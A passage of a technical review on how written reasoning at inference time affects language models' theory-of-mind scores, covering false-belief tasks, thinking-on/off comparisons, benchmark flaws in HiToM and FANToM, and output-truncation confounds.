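# Theory of mind in reasoning and non-reasoning language models, and what thinking at inference time contributes

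## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in capacity?

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what an agent knows, believes, wants or intends, and to use it to predict or choose actions. The term dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists then studied it in children, and in recent years researchers have asked the same question about large language models. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, others answer at once, and many can do either. Written reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, so one might expect it to improve theory of mind too, but whether it does depends a good deal on what is being compared.

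### The false-belief task

Most of the tests derive from one story. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed the original in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced the familiar characters, Sally and Anne, in 1985. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

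The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and so has a false belief. If she instead stays in the room and watches the move, she has a true belief, and the right answer is the box.

A model that always names the marble's real location will answer "box" both times, which is wrong for the first story and right for its twin. Another model could learn to name the first location whenever an object moves, because retellings of Sally and Anne are common in training text. It would get every false-belief story right and every twin wrong. On a test with equal numbers of both, either model would score 50%.

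Real models show lopsided scores of this sort. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested several models on reworded stories of the Sally-Anne type. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered 27.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and 90.0% of the true-belief ones. Anyone who saw only the false-belief scores, or only the true-belief scores, would have badly misjudged both models.

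Researchers make the task harder by nesting one belief inside another. "Where is the marble?" is a zeroth-order question, and "Where does Sally think it is?" is a first-order one. In a second-order version, Sally sees the move through the window without Anne noticing. Sally now knows the marble is in the box, but Anne doesn't know that she knows, so the correct answer to "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is the basket. A model that tracks only Sally's belief will wrongly answer "box". *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) traces this version to a 1985 study by Perner and Wimmer. Some current benchmarks go up to the fourth order.

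### Thinking and answering directly

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it runs the input once through a fixed stack of layers, which gives a score for every possible next token. This single pass leaves no written intermediate steps, only numbers inside the network. The model then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the process. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its answer therefore runs 500 more passes, and each pass can use the reasoning already written.

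A single pass can still do quite a lot. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model, as it answered questions about matched stories without written reasoning. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They replaced a head's output on one story with its output on the other and measured how much the answer changed. Heads in layers 29 to 35 registered whether a belief differed from the facts, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the location to give as the answer.

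Much the same set of earlier heads did that job when the story involved an outdated photograph instead of a belief, or when the story was replaced by Python code in which a copied variable kept its old value. Across all heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. So solving a simple false-belief story does not require written thinking, and at least part of the mechanism that solves it is not specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms that are specific to it.

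There are two common ways to get a model to write out its reasoning. The older is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user adds an instruction such as "let's think step by step", which any capable model can follow. The newer is to train the model to do it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the model writes several responses to the same problem and a simple program checks each final answer, but not the steps leading to it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses that scored better than the others more likely. Models trained this way, known as reasoning models, come to write long reasoning traces in which they repeatedly reconsider earlier steps and write "wait". Most of the training problems come from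 mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Few questions about what somebody believes are that easy to check, so any gain in theory of mind is largely a by-product of training on other problems.

Many reasoning models can run with thinking on or off. Each model in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family uses the same weights in both modes. In thinking mode, it writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and then answers. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty, already closed reasoning block, and the model continues from there.

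Turning thinking off does not necessarily stop a model from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Qwen3 mathematics and science questions with thinking off, and used another model to judge whether the responses contained reasoning. By that measure, 92% to 100% did, because the models had moved their working into the visible answer. "Non-thinking" therefore means little unless the experimenter also restricts what the model may write. Ackerman (2026) does this in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, using a game where models must act on what other players know. The non-thinking models may output only their action, and the first token almost entirely determines which action it is.

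### Four comparisons

Studies of reasoning and theory of mind use four kinds of comparison. The examples below come from Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which uses all four.

| Comparison | Example | Held fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | The questions | Weights and amount of thinking, often much else |
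| One model, thinking on and off | Qwen3-32B | The weights | Whether the model may reason first |
| One model at several effort levels | OpenAI's o3 | The weights, and the fact that it thinks | How much it thinks |
| An ordinary model, with and without a step-by-step prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | The weights, without the reasoning model's training | The prompt, and the reasoning it draws out |

The obvious comparison, between a reasoning model and a different non-reasoning model, is also the hardest to interpret because the two may differ in other ways. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so that pair is fairly closely matched. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI changed between GPT-4o and o3 besides the reasoning training.

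Switching thinking on and off removes this problem but introduces another, because a reasoning model with thinking off has still been through all its training. De Haan and colleagues note that Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model, which the public cannot use. An on-off comparison can show what the extra tokens do for that particular model, but it cannot show what the training did. Comparing effort levels is narrower still, since a model at low effort is usually thinking a little. The step-by-step prompt shows how much written reasoning helps a model that never had the reasoning model's training, although the reasoning it draws out is usually shorter and less practised.

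### Splitting the gap

These comparisons fit together in a simple sum. Let A stand for accuracy, R for reasoning-trained weights and B for ordinary weights. The gap between a reasoning model that thinks and an ordinary model that answers directly is then

A(R, thinking) − A(B, direct) = [A(R, thinking) − A(R, direct)] + [A(R, direct) − A(B, direct)]

The first bracket is the token effect, the part of the gap due to thinking with the weights held fixed. The second is the training effect, the part due to different weights with no thinking. Here is a worked case with invented numbers, in per cent correct:

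| | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights (B) | 50 | 55 |
| Reasoning-trained weights (R) | 60 | 80 |

The share of the 30-point gap attributed to thinking depends on which change is made first. The formula changes the weights first, giving a training effect of 60 − 50 = 10 points and a token effect of 80 − 60 = 20, so thinking seems to account for two thirds of the gain. An equally valid calculation lets the ordinary model think first and then swaps the weights. Thinking then adds 55 − 50 = 5 points and the new weights add 80 − 55 = 25, so thinking's share is a sixth.

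Both calculations are correct. In this example, 15 of the 30 points appear only when the model has both the training and the room to think, so they are attributed to whichever is added second. Splitting those points evenly is a bookkeeping choice that tells us nothing about the model. A study that reports only one order should specify which, and ideally it should report the scores for all four combinations of training and thinking.

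Wang and colleagues provide a real example from mathematics. They fine-tuned one base model in different ways on worked solutions. One version was trained both to think and to answer directly, while another was trained only on direct answers. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the first version scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, and the direct-only version scored 53.1%. The token effect was therefore about 9 points and the training effect about 24. On AIME24, a much harder contest, the corresponding scores were 29.3%, 5.0% and 2.3%, so the token effect was about 24 points and the training effect about 3.

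Leakage probably explains much of the difference. On MATH500, the version with its thinking "off" wrote almost 3,000 tokens per answer, against 430 for the direct-only model, so a good part of that 24-point "training effect" seems to come from reasoning written out in the answer. On AIME24, the same version wrote about 850 tokens and hardly ever used words like "wait", though AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In theory-of-mind tests, too, A(R, direct) has to be measured on answers without written-out reasoning.

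This cell also tends to be missing. For the DeepSeek pair, Gong and colleagues test V3 answering directly, V3 with a step-by-step prompt, and R1 thinking, but not R1 answering directly. For Qwen3, they test the same weights with thinking on and off, but no version without the reasoning training. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", comes closer to a full design. It varies the amount of thinking in Qwen3 with the weights fixed, and separately scores other open models at successive stages of their training.

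### Capacity or control

Even with a perfect split, we would know how many points come from thinking but not what the thinking does, which is the more interesting question. Two possible answers are worth distinguishing.

Thinking might add a capacity, meaning the ability to infer the mental states a task depends on. A model without this capacity cannot infer, in a single pass, that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. Or thinking might add a control step, which uses mental states already inferred to override a default response. A player without this step can know that a teammate has the right information and still tell them, because telling is what helpful players do.

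Psychologists draw a similar distinction between competence and performance. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) apply it to language models, which can fail a test either because they lack the ability in question or because the test also demands something else. They also distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. Capacity, as used here, falls somewhere between those two. The model must work out the belief, so a lookup table would not count, but it need not do so the way people do. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly divides reasoning in general into mechanisms that an ordinary model already has and learned rules for when to use them.

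The two accounts make different predictions, and at least three can be tested.

When a model acts wrongly without thinking, one test is to ask it directly, still without thinking, what the other person believes. It should answer correctly if thinking supplies only a control step, and incorrectly if it lacks the capacity. But the question itself tells the model which belief to work out, so a correct answer shows that the model can do this on request and doesn't show whether it had done so when it acted.

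The next test replaces the story with a list of who believes what and leaves the decision to the model. If the model's difficulty was inferring the beliefs, its behaviour should improve. If it had already inferred them but failed to act on them, the list should make little difference. A lack of improvement is more informative than an improvement, because the list also makes the beliefs harder to overlook and so might help a model that only had trouble acting on them.

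The two tests are most useful together. If a model answers correctly when asked and also acts correctly once it has the list, it can evidently work out beliefs, so it does not lack the capacity outright. But it probably had not worked them out while playing, since the list would then have hardly helped. Neither account quite describes a model that can work out beliefs but doesn't do so during play. Ackerman ran both tests on the same models, so this explanation may apply to them.

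The last prediction concerns repeated samples, since most models can give different answers to the same question if the user allows some randomness. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, and de Haan and colleagues propose using it to compare reasoning models with their base models on theory of mind. If a model that usually answers wrongly without thinking sometimes gives the right answer, thinking may only be making that answer more frequent. That fits a control step, where the model usually gives the default answer. If the capacity is missing, extra attempts should do no better than extra guesses. But a weak ability to work out beliefs would also beat guessing, so a good pass@k score is better evidence against a missing capacity than for a control step.

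Guessing is a serious problem for this test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Sally's marble can be in only two places, so a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. With fifteen possible containers, ten random guesses still include the right answer about half the time. Pass@k can provide evidence about theory of mind only when there are many possible answers or the score is well above what guessing would give.

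## Do reasoning models score higher on questions about what characters believe?

Reasoning models score higher on some benchmarks but not on others. On one benchmark, the result depends on whether the question comes with a list of possible answers. Gong and colleagues compared nine models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with rather different kinds of questions.

HiToM uses longer versions of the Sally-Anne story. In one, Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom with a green pepper. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves, and Jacob leaves after her. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves. Lucas leaves next, and Alexander moves the pepper to a blue suitcase. The questions run from zeroth to fourth order, with fifteen containers to choose from. In some stories, characters also make claims, possibly lies, about the object.

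Each ToMATO question is about a conversation between two characters, both played by language models. The model being tested reads the transcript and answers what one character believes, wants, feels, intends or knows, or what one character thinks is in the other's mind. In one transcript, Liam presses his friend Ethan about money trouble, and the question is how Liam feels when he says a particular line. ToMBench covers a similar range of mental states in short everyday stories, and Gong and colleagues class its questions as first-order.

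The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the non-reasoning model or mode first in each cell.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

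Reasoning models score higher than non-reasoning models in all five comparisons on ToMBench, lower in all five on ToMATO, and higher in two of five on HiToM. Many of the margins are small. On ToMATO, for example, o3 scores half a point below GPT-4o.

The two Qwen3 rows matter most here because each compares the same weights with and without thinking. On HiToM, thinking lowered the 8B model's score by 7.7 points and raised the 32B model's by 9.4. Perhaps thinking helps with these stories only when a model is fairly large, but the two models also learned to think in different ways. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba gave the 32B model its two modes by fine-tuning it on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The 8B model learned both modes by imitating larger models.

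Model size alone can change the effect of thinking, at least on a different task. *Entertain, then Cancel* tested how often models take a weaker word to rule out a stronger one, as when "warm" suggests "not hot". Thinking made Qwen3-4B do this less often, by 7.7 points, and Qwen3-8B more often, by 5.5. Both models learned their thinking and non-thinking modes from larger models, so whether a model was trained this way cannot explain the opposite effects.

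The HiToM scores also vary between experiments. Qwen3-32B without thinking scored 58.6% in the main comparison but 52.5% when Gong and colleagues used it as the baseline for a test of step-by-step prompts. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4% and 66.5% in the same two experiments. A six-point gap on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that thinking affects performance.

### Belief questions alone

The overall ToMATO and ToMBench scores mix beliefs with desires, emotions and other mental states. On ToMBench's belief questions, reasoning again gives higher scores in all five comparisons, and some of the gains are larger. Qwen3-8B rises from 65.6% to 83.3% with thinking on, and R1 scores 90.2% against V3's 81.2%. GPT-4o already scored 90.9%, which left o3 little room to improve. Scores on older tests are often this close to the maximum. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models questions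 based on a wide range of psychological tasks and had them answer directly. On the task types that earlier benchmarks used, average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%.

ToMATO separates first-order beliefs (what Liam believes) from second-order ones (what Liam thinks Ethan believes). On first-order beliefs, the reasoning model scores about the same as its non-reasoning counterpart or slightly higher in four of the five pairs, and only R1 scores lower. On second-order beliefs, the reasoning model scores lower in all five, although one might have expected written steps to help with such questions. Qwen3-8B drops from 59.5% to 49.3% with reasoning, while Qwen3-32B drops by only about a point.

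### Removing the answer options

Gong and colleagues read the reasoning traces behind wrong answers and noticed that the models often worked backwards from the options. A model would pick an option, look for support in the story, and then try another, instead of following the pepper from one container to the next. The researchers call this option matching.

In a test of how much the answer options mattered, the models had to name the container themselves instead of choosing from HiToM's fifteen options. Their answers are easy to score because every correct answer appears in the story. Without the options, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off.

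The effect of thinking on Qwen3-8B's score reverses when the answer options are removed. For the same weights and the same stories, thinking lowers the score by 7.6 points with the options and raises it by 11.9 points without them.

The non-thinking mode got worse without the options because a list of containers narrows down the possible answers. The improvement with thinking is harder to explain, since removing the options gives the model no new information about the story. Option matching would explain it, but so could the study's limit on output length. Going through fifteen options probably makes a trace longer, and the limit may have cut off some traces before they reached an answer.

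Gong and colleagues also hid the answer options until a model had finished thinking. This improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where a question can have many reasonable answers. For example, one ToMBench question asks why a child on a playground smiles at another. Without the options, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the smile was a signal to go to the park, which was not one of the choices. Option matching plausibly explains some of the reasoning models' losses on HiToM, but not those on ToMATO.

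Answer options also have large effects on models that are not thinking. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked four recent models about nested beliefs without requesting extended thinking, first with no options and then with seven. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, Gemini 3 Flash gained about ten points, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. For three of the four models, adding options changed the score by more than most of the gaps between reasoning and non-reasoning models in the table above.

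### Getting every question right

FANToM is a benchmark of group conversations in which one person leaves, the others discuss something, and the absent person comes back. Some questions ask what a participant believes about the part they missed. Others ask the model to list who could answer a question about that part, or who has access to a particular piece of information. To guard against lucky answers, the strictest score counts a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

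Kim and colleagues used 64 of these conversations. GPT-4o passed 11.1% of them when it answered directly and 40.7% with a step-by-step prompt. None of the reasoning models scored higher than 40.7%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 37.9%, as did OpenAI's o1 in one of its settings, while o3-mini scored between 0% and 1.9%, or about one conversation at most.

The GPT-4o result is good evidence that written reasoning can help, since only the prompt changed. The prompt also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 1.9% to 17.0% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0% to 11.3%. The comparison with o1 and R1 is weaker evidence, because those are different models from GPT-4o and Kim and colleagues did not test them with thinking off.

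This score is strict because a model passes a conversation only if it answers all of the roughly 17 questions correctly. If a model gets each question right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability p^17. A model with p = 0.88 passes 11% of conversations, and one with p = 0.95 passes 42%. GPT-4o's gain of almost 30 points could therefore come from getting about seven more questions right in every hundred. This is only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster.

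For the same reason, a model that scores near zero may still be able to follow the conversation. In 35.8% of conversations, o3-mini at its highest effort setting correctly answered all the questions about who could answer, and in 33.3% it correctly answered all those about who had access to the information. It almost never got these and the belief questions all right in the same conversation. The answer format may also have affected the scores, since Kim and colleagues had to give the reasoning models extra instructions on how to present their answers, and the scores were much lower without them.

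Newer models score much higher than older ones. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the all-questions measure, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and 87.5% for people in the original study. The rerun did not compare the same models with thinking on and off, so its results don't establish how much of the improvement comes from thinking. It also used a fifth of the benchmark and had a language model grade the answers, so small differences from the older scores mean little.

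A model that answers every question about a story correctly may still not have worked out what each character believes. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the beliefs of each character in a ToMBench story. In some cases, a model answered every question about the story correctly but listed a character as knowing about something that happened while they were away. Models also ranked differently on the two tasks. Google's Gemma-3 27B came second of nine at listing beliefs and last at answering the questions.

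### How deep the deep questions go

HiToM may not be the best test of what thinking adds, even though it is the only one of Gong and colleagues' three benchmarks that goes beyond second-order questions. An audit by You and colleagues found that most of HiToM's fourth-order questions do not require a model to keep four different perspectives apart.

In the pepper story, for example, the question is where Sophia thinks Jacob thinks Lily thinks Alexander thinks the pepper is. Sophia left after the first move, believing the pepper was in the blue bottle, and she has no reason to suppose that anyone thinks it is elsewhere. Her own belief is therefore enough to answer the question, even though it names four people.

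With the names reversed, the question is where Alexander thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks Sophia thinks it is. Alexander believes it is in the suitcase. He thinks Lily believes it is in the pantry, because she left after moving it there. He also thinks that Lily thinks Jacob believes it is in the bottle. Jacob and Sophia last saw the same move, so adding Sophia doesn't change that answer, and the four layers depend on three different moves.

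You and colleagues call this number the effective order. They take the first name in the question, then the first two names, then the first three, and so on. For each of these shorter chains they find the latest event that settles the belief. If s₁ is the event for the first name, s₂ the event for the first two, and so on up to s_k, the effective order is the number of different events among them:

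r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}| ≤ k

A fourth-order question has its full depth only if r = 4. Only three (2.5%) of HiToM's 120 different fourth-order questions meet this condition, and 89 have an effective order of one or two. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer matches either the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location. A model cannot simply exploit this overlap, because it would have to pick the right shallower answer, but it can make a mistake in following the chain of beliefs and still often answer correctly.

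In Gong and colleagues' study, R1 was ahead of V3 at zeroth and first order, but at fourth order R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%. Few of the fourth-order questions really involve beliefs nested that deeply, so a breakdown of long reasoning on deeply nested beliefs is unlikely to be the whole reason R1 did so badly. For the same reason, V3's score, which stayed between 60% and 65% from first order to fourth, does not show that it can track four minds at once.

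The benchmark's answer key is also inconsistent. HiToM contains every question twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. You and colleagues found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions, 55 of them at fourth order. Gong and colleagues evidently used both copies, since they count 233 zeroth-order questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in both modes, and HiToM has only 120 distinct zeroth-order questions. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of each question can score at most 77% at fourth order.

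If Gong and colleagues also kept the two prompts as published, half of the "non-thinking" answers on HiToM followed a request to reason in writing. One prompt they reproduce contains such a request. The HiToM comparison would then be partly between two kinds of written reasoning, and its gaps would understate or overstate the effect of thinking tokens by an unknown amount.

### Later tests with thinking on and off

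You et al. also built a replacement, HopToM, in which every main question has its full effective order and the model must answer without options. They ran the same four recent models in several ways. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Thinking on | 60.5 | 57.9 |

The rows may not cover the same questions. For example, the direct answers are for stories told both as prose and as dialogue, while the step-by-step results are for prose only. Still, thinking scores about 40 points higher than direct answers, whereas no overall gap in Gong and colleagues' table exceeds 15 points in either direction.

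Writing out a reasoning trace may raise scores by giving a model room to follow the whole chain of names in a question. You et al. examined two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answering without thinking first. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shallower version of the question. The models often seemed to follow the chain part of the way and then stop.

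However, HopToM tests a demanding kind of record-keeping. In a small trial, 20 people who could not reread the stories correctly answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions and 11.7% of the fifth-order ones. A simple program answered all 90 questions in a test set when given a correct record of who saw what and who knew about it. Thinking at inference time clearly helps models with such problems, but solving them is very different from guessing what somebody believes in an ordinary conversation.

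*PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) compares three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on, each with the same weights in both modes. The questions come from exchanges on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model reads the original post and one reply, then predicts what the poster will believe, feel or intend in their next message, choosing from four options. The comparison used 400 questions for each kind of mental state.

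| Thinking off, then on (%) | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 66.0, 63.5 | 25.3, 25.0 | 60.8, 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 71.8, 69.8 | 35.8, 41.3 | 73.8, 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 80.5, 79.0 | 41.0, 48.8 | 75.0, 74.5 |

With thinking on, the three models answered ten, eight and six fewer belief questions correctly out of 400. These drops are too small to show that thinking hurts performance on belief questions, but there is no sign that it helps. On emotion questions, the two larger models answered 22 and 31 more correctly, while the smallest stayed at the level of random guessing.

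Zamani and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning has more to infer about emotions, because people state their beliefs openly and only hint at their emotions. This may be part of the explanation, since the original post does state the poster's starting view. But the model still has to predict the new belief without seeing the message that expresses it. A more obvious difference from HopToM is that nothing in the post or the reply settles what the poster will think next, so a longer trace has no chain of events to follow. However, this explanation applies equally to emotion, where thinking did help. The emotion result is also less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answer key from the hidden messages, and when three people read those messages and chose answers themselves, they agreed much less often about emotions than about beliefs.

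## Does thinking for longer improve belief tracking?

With thinking turned on, a reasoning model may write a few hundred tokens about one question and several thousand about the next. Thinking helped a lot on HopToM's nested questions but hardly at all on PerSo's belief questions, so perhaps models sometimes think too little or too much. At first glance, experiments that directly vary the amount of thinking seem to provide evidence against long thinking.

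Gong and colleagues tested o3 at different effort settings. On HiToM, it scored 83.8% at the lowest setting and 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made little difference. HiToM includes two copies of each question, and its answer key sometimes gives them different answers, so a model that answers both copies the same way can score at most 88.5%. The low-effort score is close to that limit.

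Because Qwen3 is an open model, the researchers could stop its thinking after a fixed number of tokens by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning block, which forced an answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM when they cut it off at 1,500 tokens, compared with 48.1% when it thought without this limit and 55.8% when it didn't think at all. The benefit was much smaller on ToMATO, where a limit of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%, slightly below the 73.2% it scored without thinking.

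No single limit suited every model and benchmark, so Gong and colleagues also tried cutting off reasoning based on what the model writes. When a model is about to write "wait" for the third time, a sign that it is still reconsidering earlier steps, the software inserts a sentence that makes it answer immediately. On HiToM, four of the five open models gained between 4 and 13 points. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, gained the most, rising from 57.1% to 70.1%. On ToMBench, no model gained more than 0.2 points and one lost 2.9.

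For Qwen3-8B, the "wait" rule did little more than undo the effect of thinking. With the rule, the model scored 55.7% on HiToM and 70.0% on ToMATO, almost exactly its scores with thinking off.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long thinking hurts performance on complex theory-of-mind questions and that a moderate amount works best. Some written reasoning does seem to help on HiToM, where a step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's score with thinking off from 52.5% to 64.7%. It is harder to establish whether a lot of reasoning does harm.

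### Long traces and hard questions

Part of the evidence is a correlation between longer responses and wrong answers. On HiToM, most of R1's incorrect responses were about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, and its correct responses were usually shorter. This could happen even if every extra token helped, because models write more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong.

Suppose a model writes short traces for easy questions and gets 90% right. It writes long traces for hard questions and gets 40% right, but would have got 20% right with short ones. Long traces would then be associated with wrong answers, even though they doubled the model's score on the hard questions. Gong and colleagues' breakdown fits this explanation, since R1's long, wrong responses become more common as the order of the question rises.

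Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on ParaphrasedToMi, their set of reworded Sally-Anne stories based on the older ToMi benchmark. All the reasoning models wrote significantly more tokens for questions about beliefs than for factual questions about the same kind of story, which they answered almost perfectly. On the belief questions, they also wrote longer traces when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. R1 went through an average of 9.69 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.21 before a right one.

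The pattern mostly disappeared on MMToM-QA, where a model reads about someone searching a home and infers what that person believes or is looking for. Traces for right answers were about as long as those for wrong answers, or longer, and R1 averaged 6.45 lines of thought for right answers and 6.83 for wrong ones. More effort also helped o3-mini, whose accuracy on the belief questions rose from 71.6% at low effort to 94.2% at medium and 97.1% at high. o1 scored 96.1% at low effort and stayed at about that level with more.

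### Traces that ran out of room

The effort and cut-off experiments avoid the problem of hard questions because the model answers the same questions at every setting. Their weakness is the limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. At four to five characters per token, which is typical of English, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same range in which R1's errors are concentrated.

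A model that reaches the length limit while still thinking never gives an answer, and a scoring program would probably count that as wrong. Gong and colleagues don't say how they scored such responses. The latest version of their paper, from March 2026, includes pseudo-code for the "wait" rule but not the scoring code. In the pseudo-code, a response that reaches the maximum length ends without a final step to obtain an answer.

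Truncation could explain many of these findings. If so, cutting Qwen3-8B off at 1,500 tokens would help because it guarantees an answer, and the "wait" rule would help when it takes effect in time. Truncation would do the most damage on HiToM, which has the longest traces, and on higher-order questions. It could also explain o3's decline, because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards a model's output limit, so at high effort o3 could reach the limit before answering.

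The best limit for Qwen3-32B on HiToM, 2,000 tokens, suggests the same thing. It was only 48 tokens below the general maximum. If that maximum applied to the ordinary runs, the limit removed almost no thinking, and its main effect was to make the model answer.

Truncation could explain all of Qwen3-8B's 22.5-point gain only if at least 22.5% of its original responses were unfinished, and that assumes every forced answer was right. If only half of the forced answers were right, the minimum rises to 45%, which is high but possible. The researchers also set the temperature to 0 where they could, so the models always chose the most likely next token. Alibaba and DeepSeek advise against this for their reasoning models because it can cause endless repetition.

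Unfinished traces probably don't explain all of the apparent harm. Besides option matching, Gong and colleagues found several other kinds of mistake in the reasoning. In one, a model concluded that Owen knew about a move that happened after he had left. In others, models took a character's claim about an object as proof of where it was. But the researchers don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred, so unfinished traces could still explain most of the apparent harm. Counting them and repeating the test with a much higher limit would largely settle how much they contribute.

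### Other ways to vary the amount

*Entertain, then Cancel* has a better design for testing the effect of thinking length. It compared Qwen3's answers when the model could think for up to 8,192 tokens with its answers under much smaller budgets, after which it had to answer. It also compared two ways of stopping the model, because Qwen3's usual stopping phrase mentions limited time, which might itself affect the answer.

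How Qwen3-8B interpreted the word "some" depended heavily on how much it thought. Compared with no thinking, a budget of 128 tokens made the model 37.2 points more likely to take "some" to mean "not all". The increase was 5.1 points at 512 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens the model was 21.8 points less likely to read the word this way. Closing the reasoning without the usual phrase gave a similar drop of 24.4 points. So more thinking can reverse the effect of a little thinking, even when the model always has to answer. But the reversal is not a loss of accuracy, because both readings of "some" are reasonable. The task also doesn't require the model to track anyone's beliefs from one event to the next.

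The amount of thinking hardly mattered in a small comparison by Bawatneh and colleagues, who used 21 stories for which people had listed and labelled the characters' beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled beliefs with 93.0% accuracy with thinking off and 92.9% with it on. GPT-5 scored 92.0% at low effort and 92.5% at medium. When Gemini had to list the beliefs itself, thinking lowered its score slightly, from 65.3 to 64.6 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented beliefs.

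You et al. compared a simple step-by-step prompt with two methods, TimeToM and RecToM, that break each HopToM question into many separate calls to a model. TimeToM used about 86,000 tokens per story to answer five questions, and its average accuracy was 55.3%. RecToM used about 165,000 tokens and averaged 54.9%. The simple prompt scored 55.2%.

These averages combine opposite effects at different depths. On fourth-order questions, TimeToM scored 48.3% and RecToM 45.0%, against 39.3% for the simple prompt. On first-order questions, they scored 72.5% and 74.5%, against 90.3%. Breaking a question into steps seems to help when it contains several layers of belief and to hurt when it contains only one. This differs from Gong and colleagues' explanation, in which long reasoning does the most damage on complex questions.

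### One average, very different answers

Average accuracy can also stay the same even when the pattern of a model's answers changes. In Kim and colleagues' ParaphrasedToMi test, o3-mini averaged about 64% at every effort level. At low effort it did about equally well on false-belief and true-belief questions, but at high effort its scores on the two were lopsided.

| Model and effort | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Average (%) | H − F | d′ |
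|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 0.280 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 | 0.290 | 1.02 |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 0.280 | 2.01 |
| o1, low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 | 0.355 | 1.84 |
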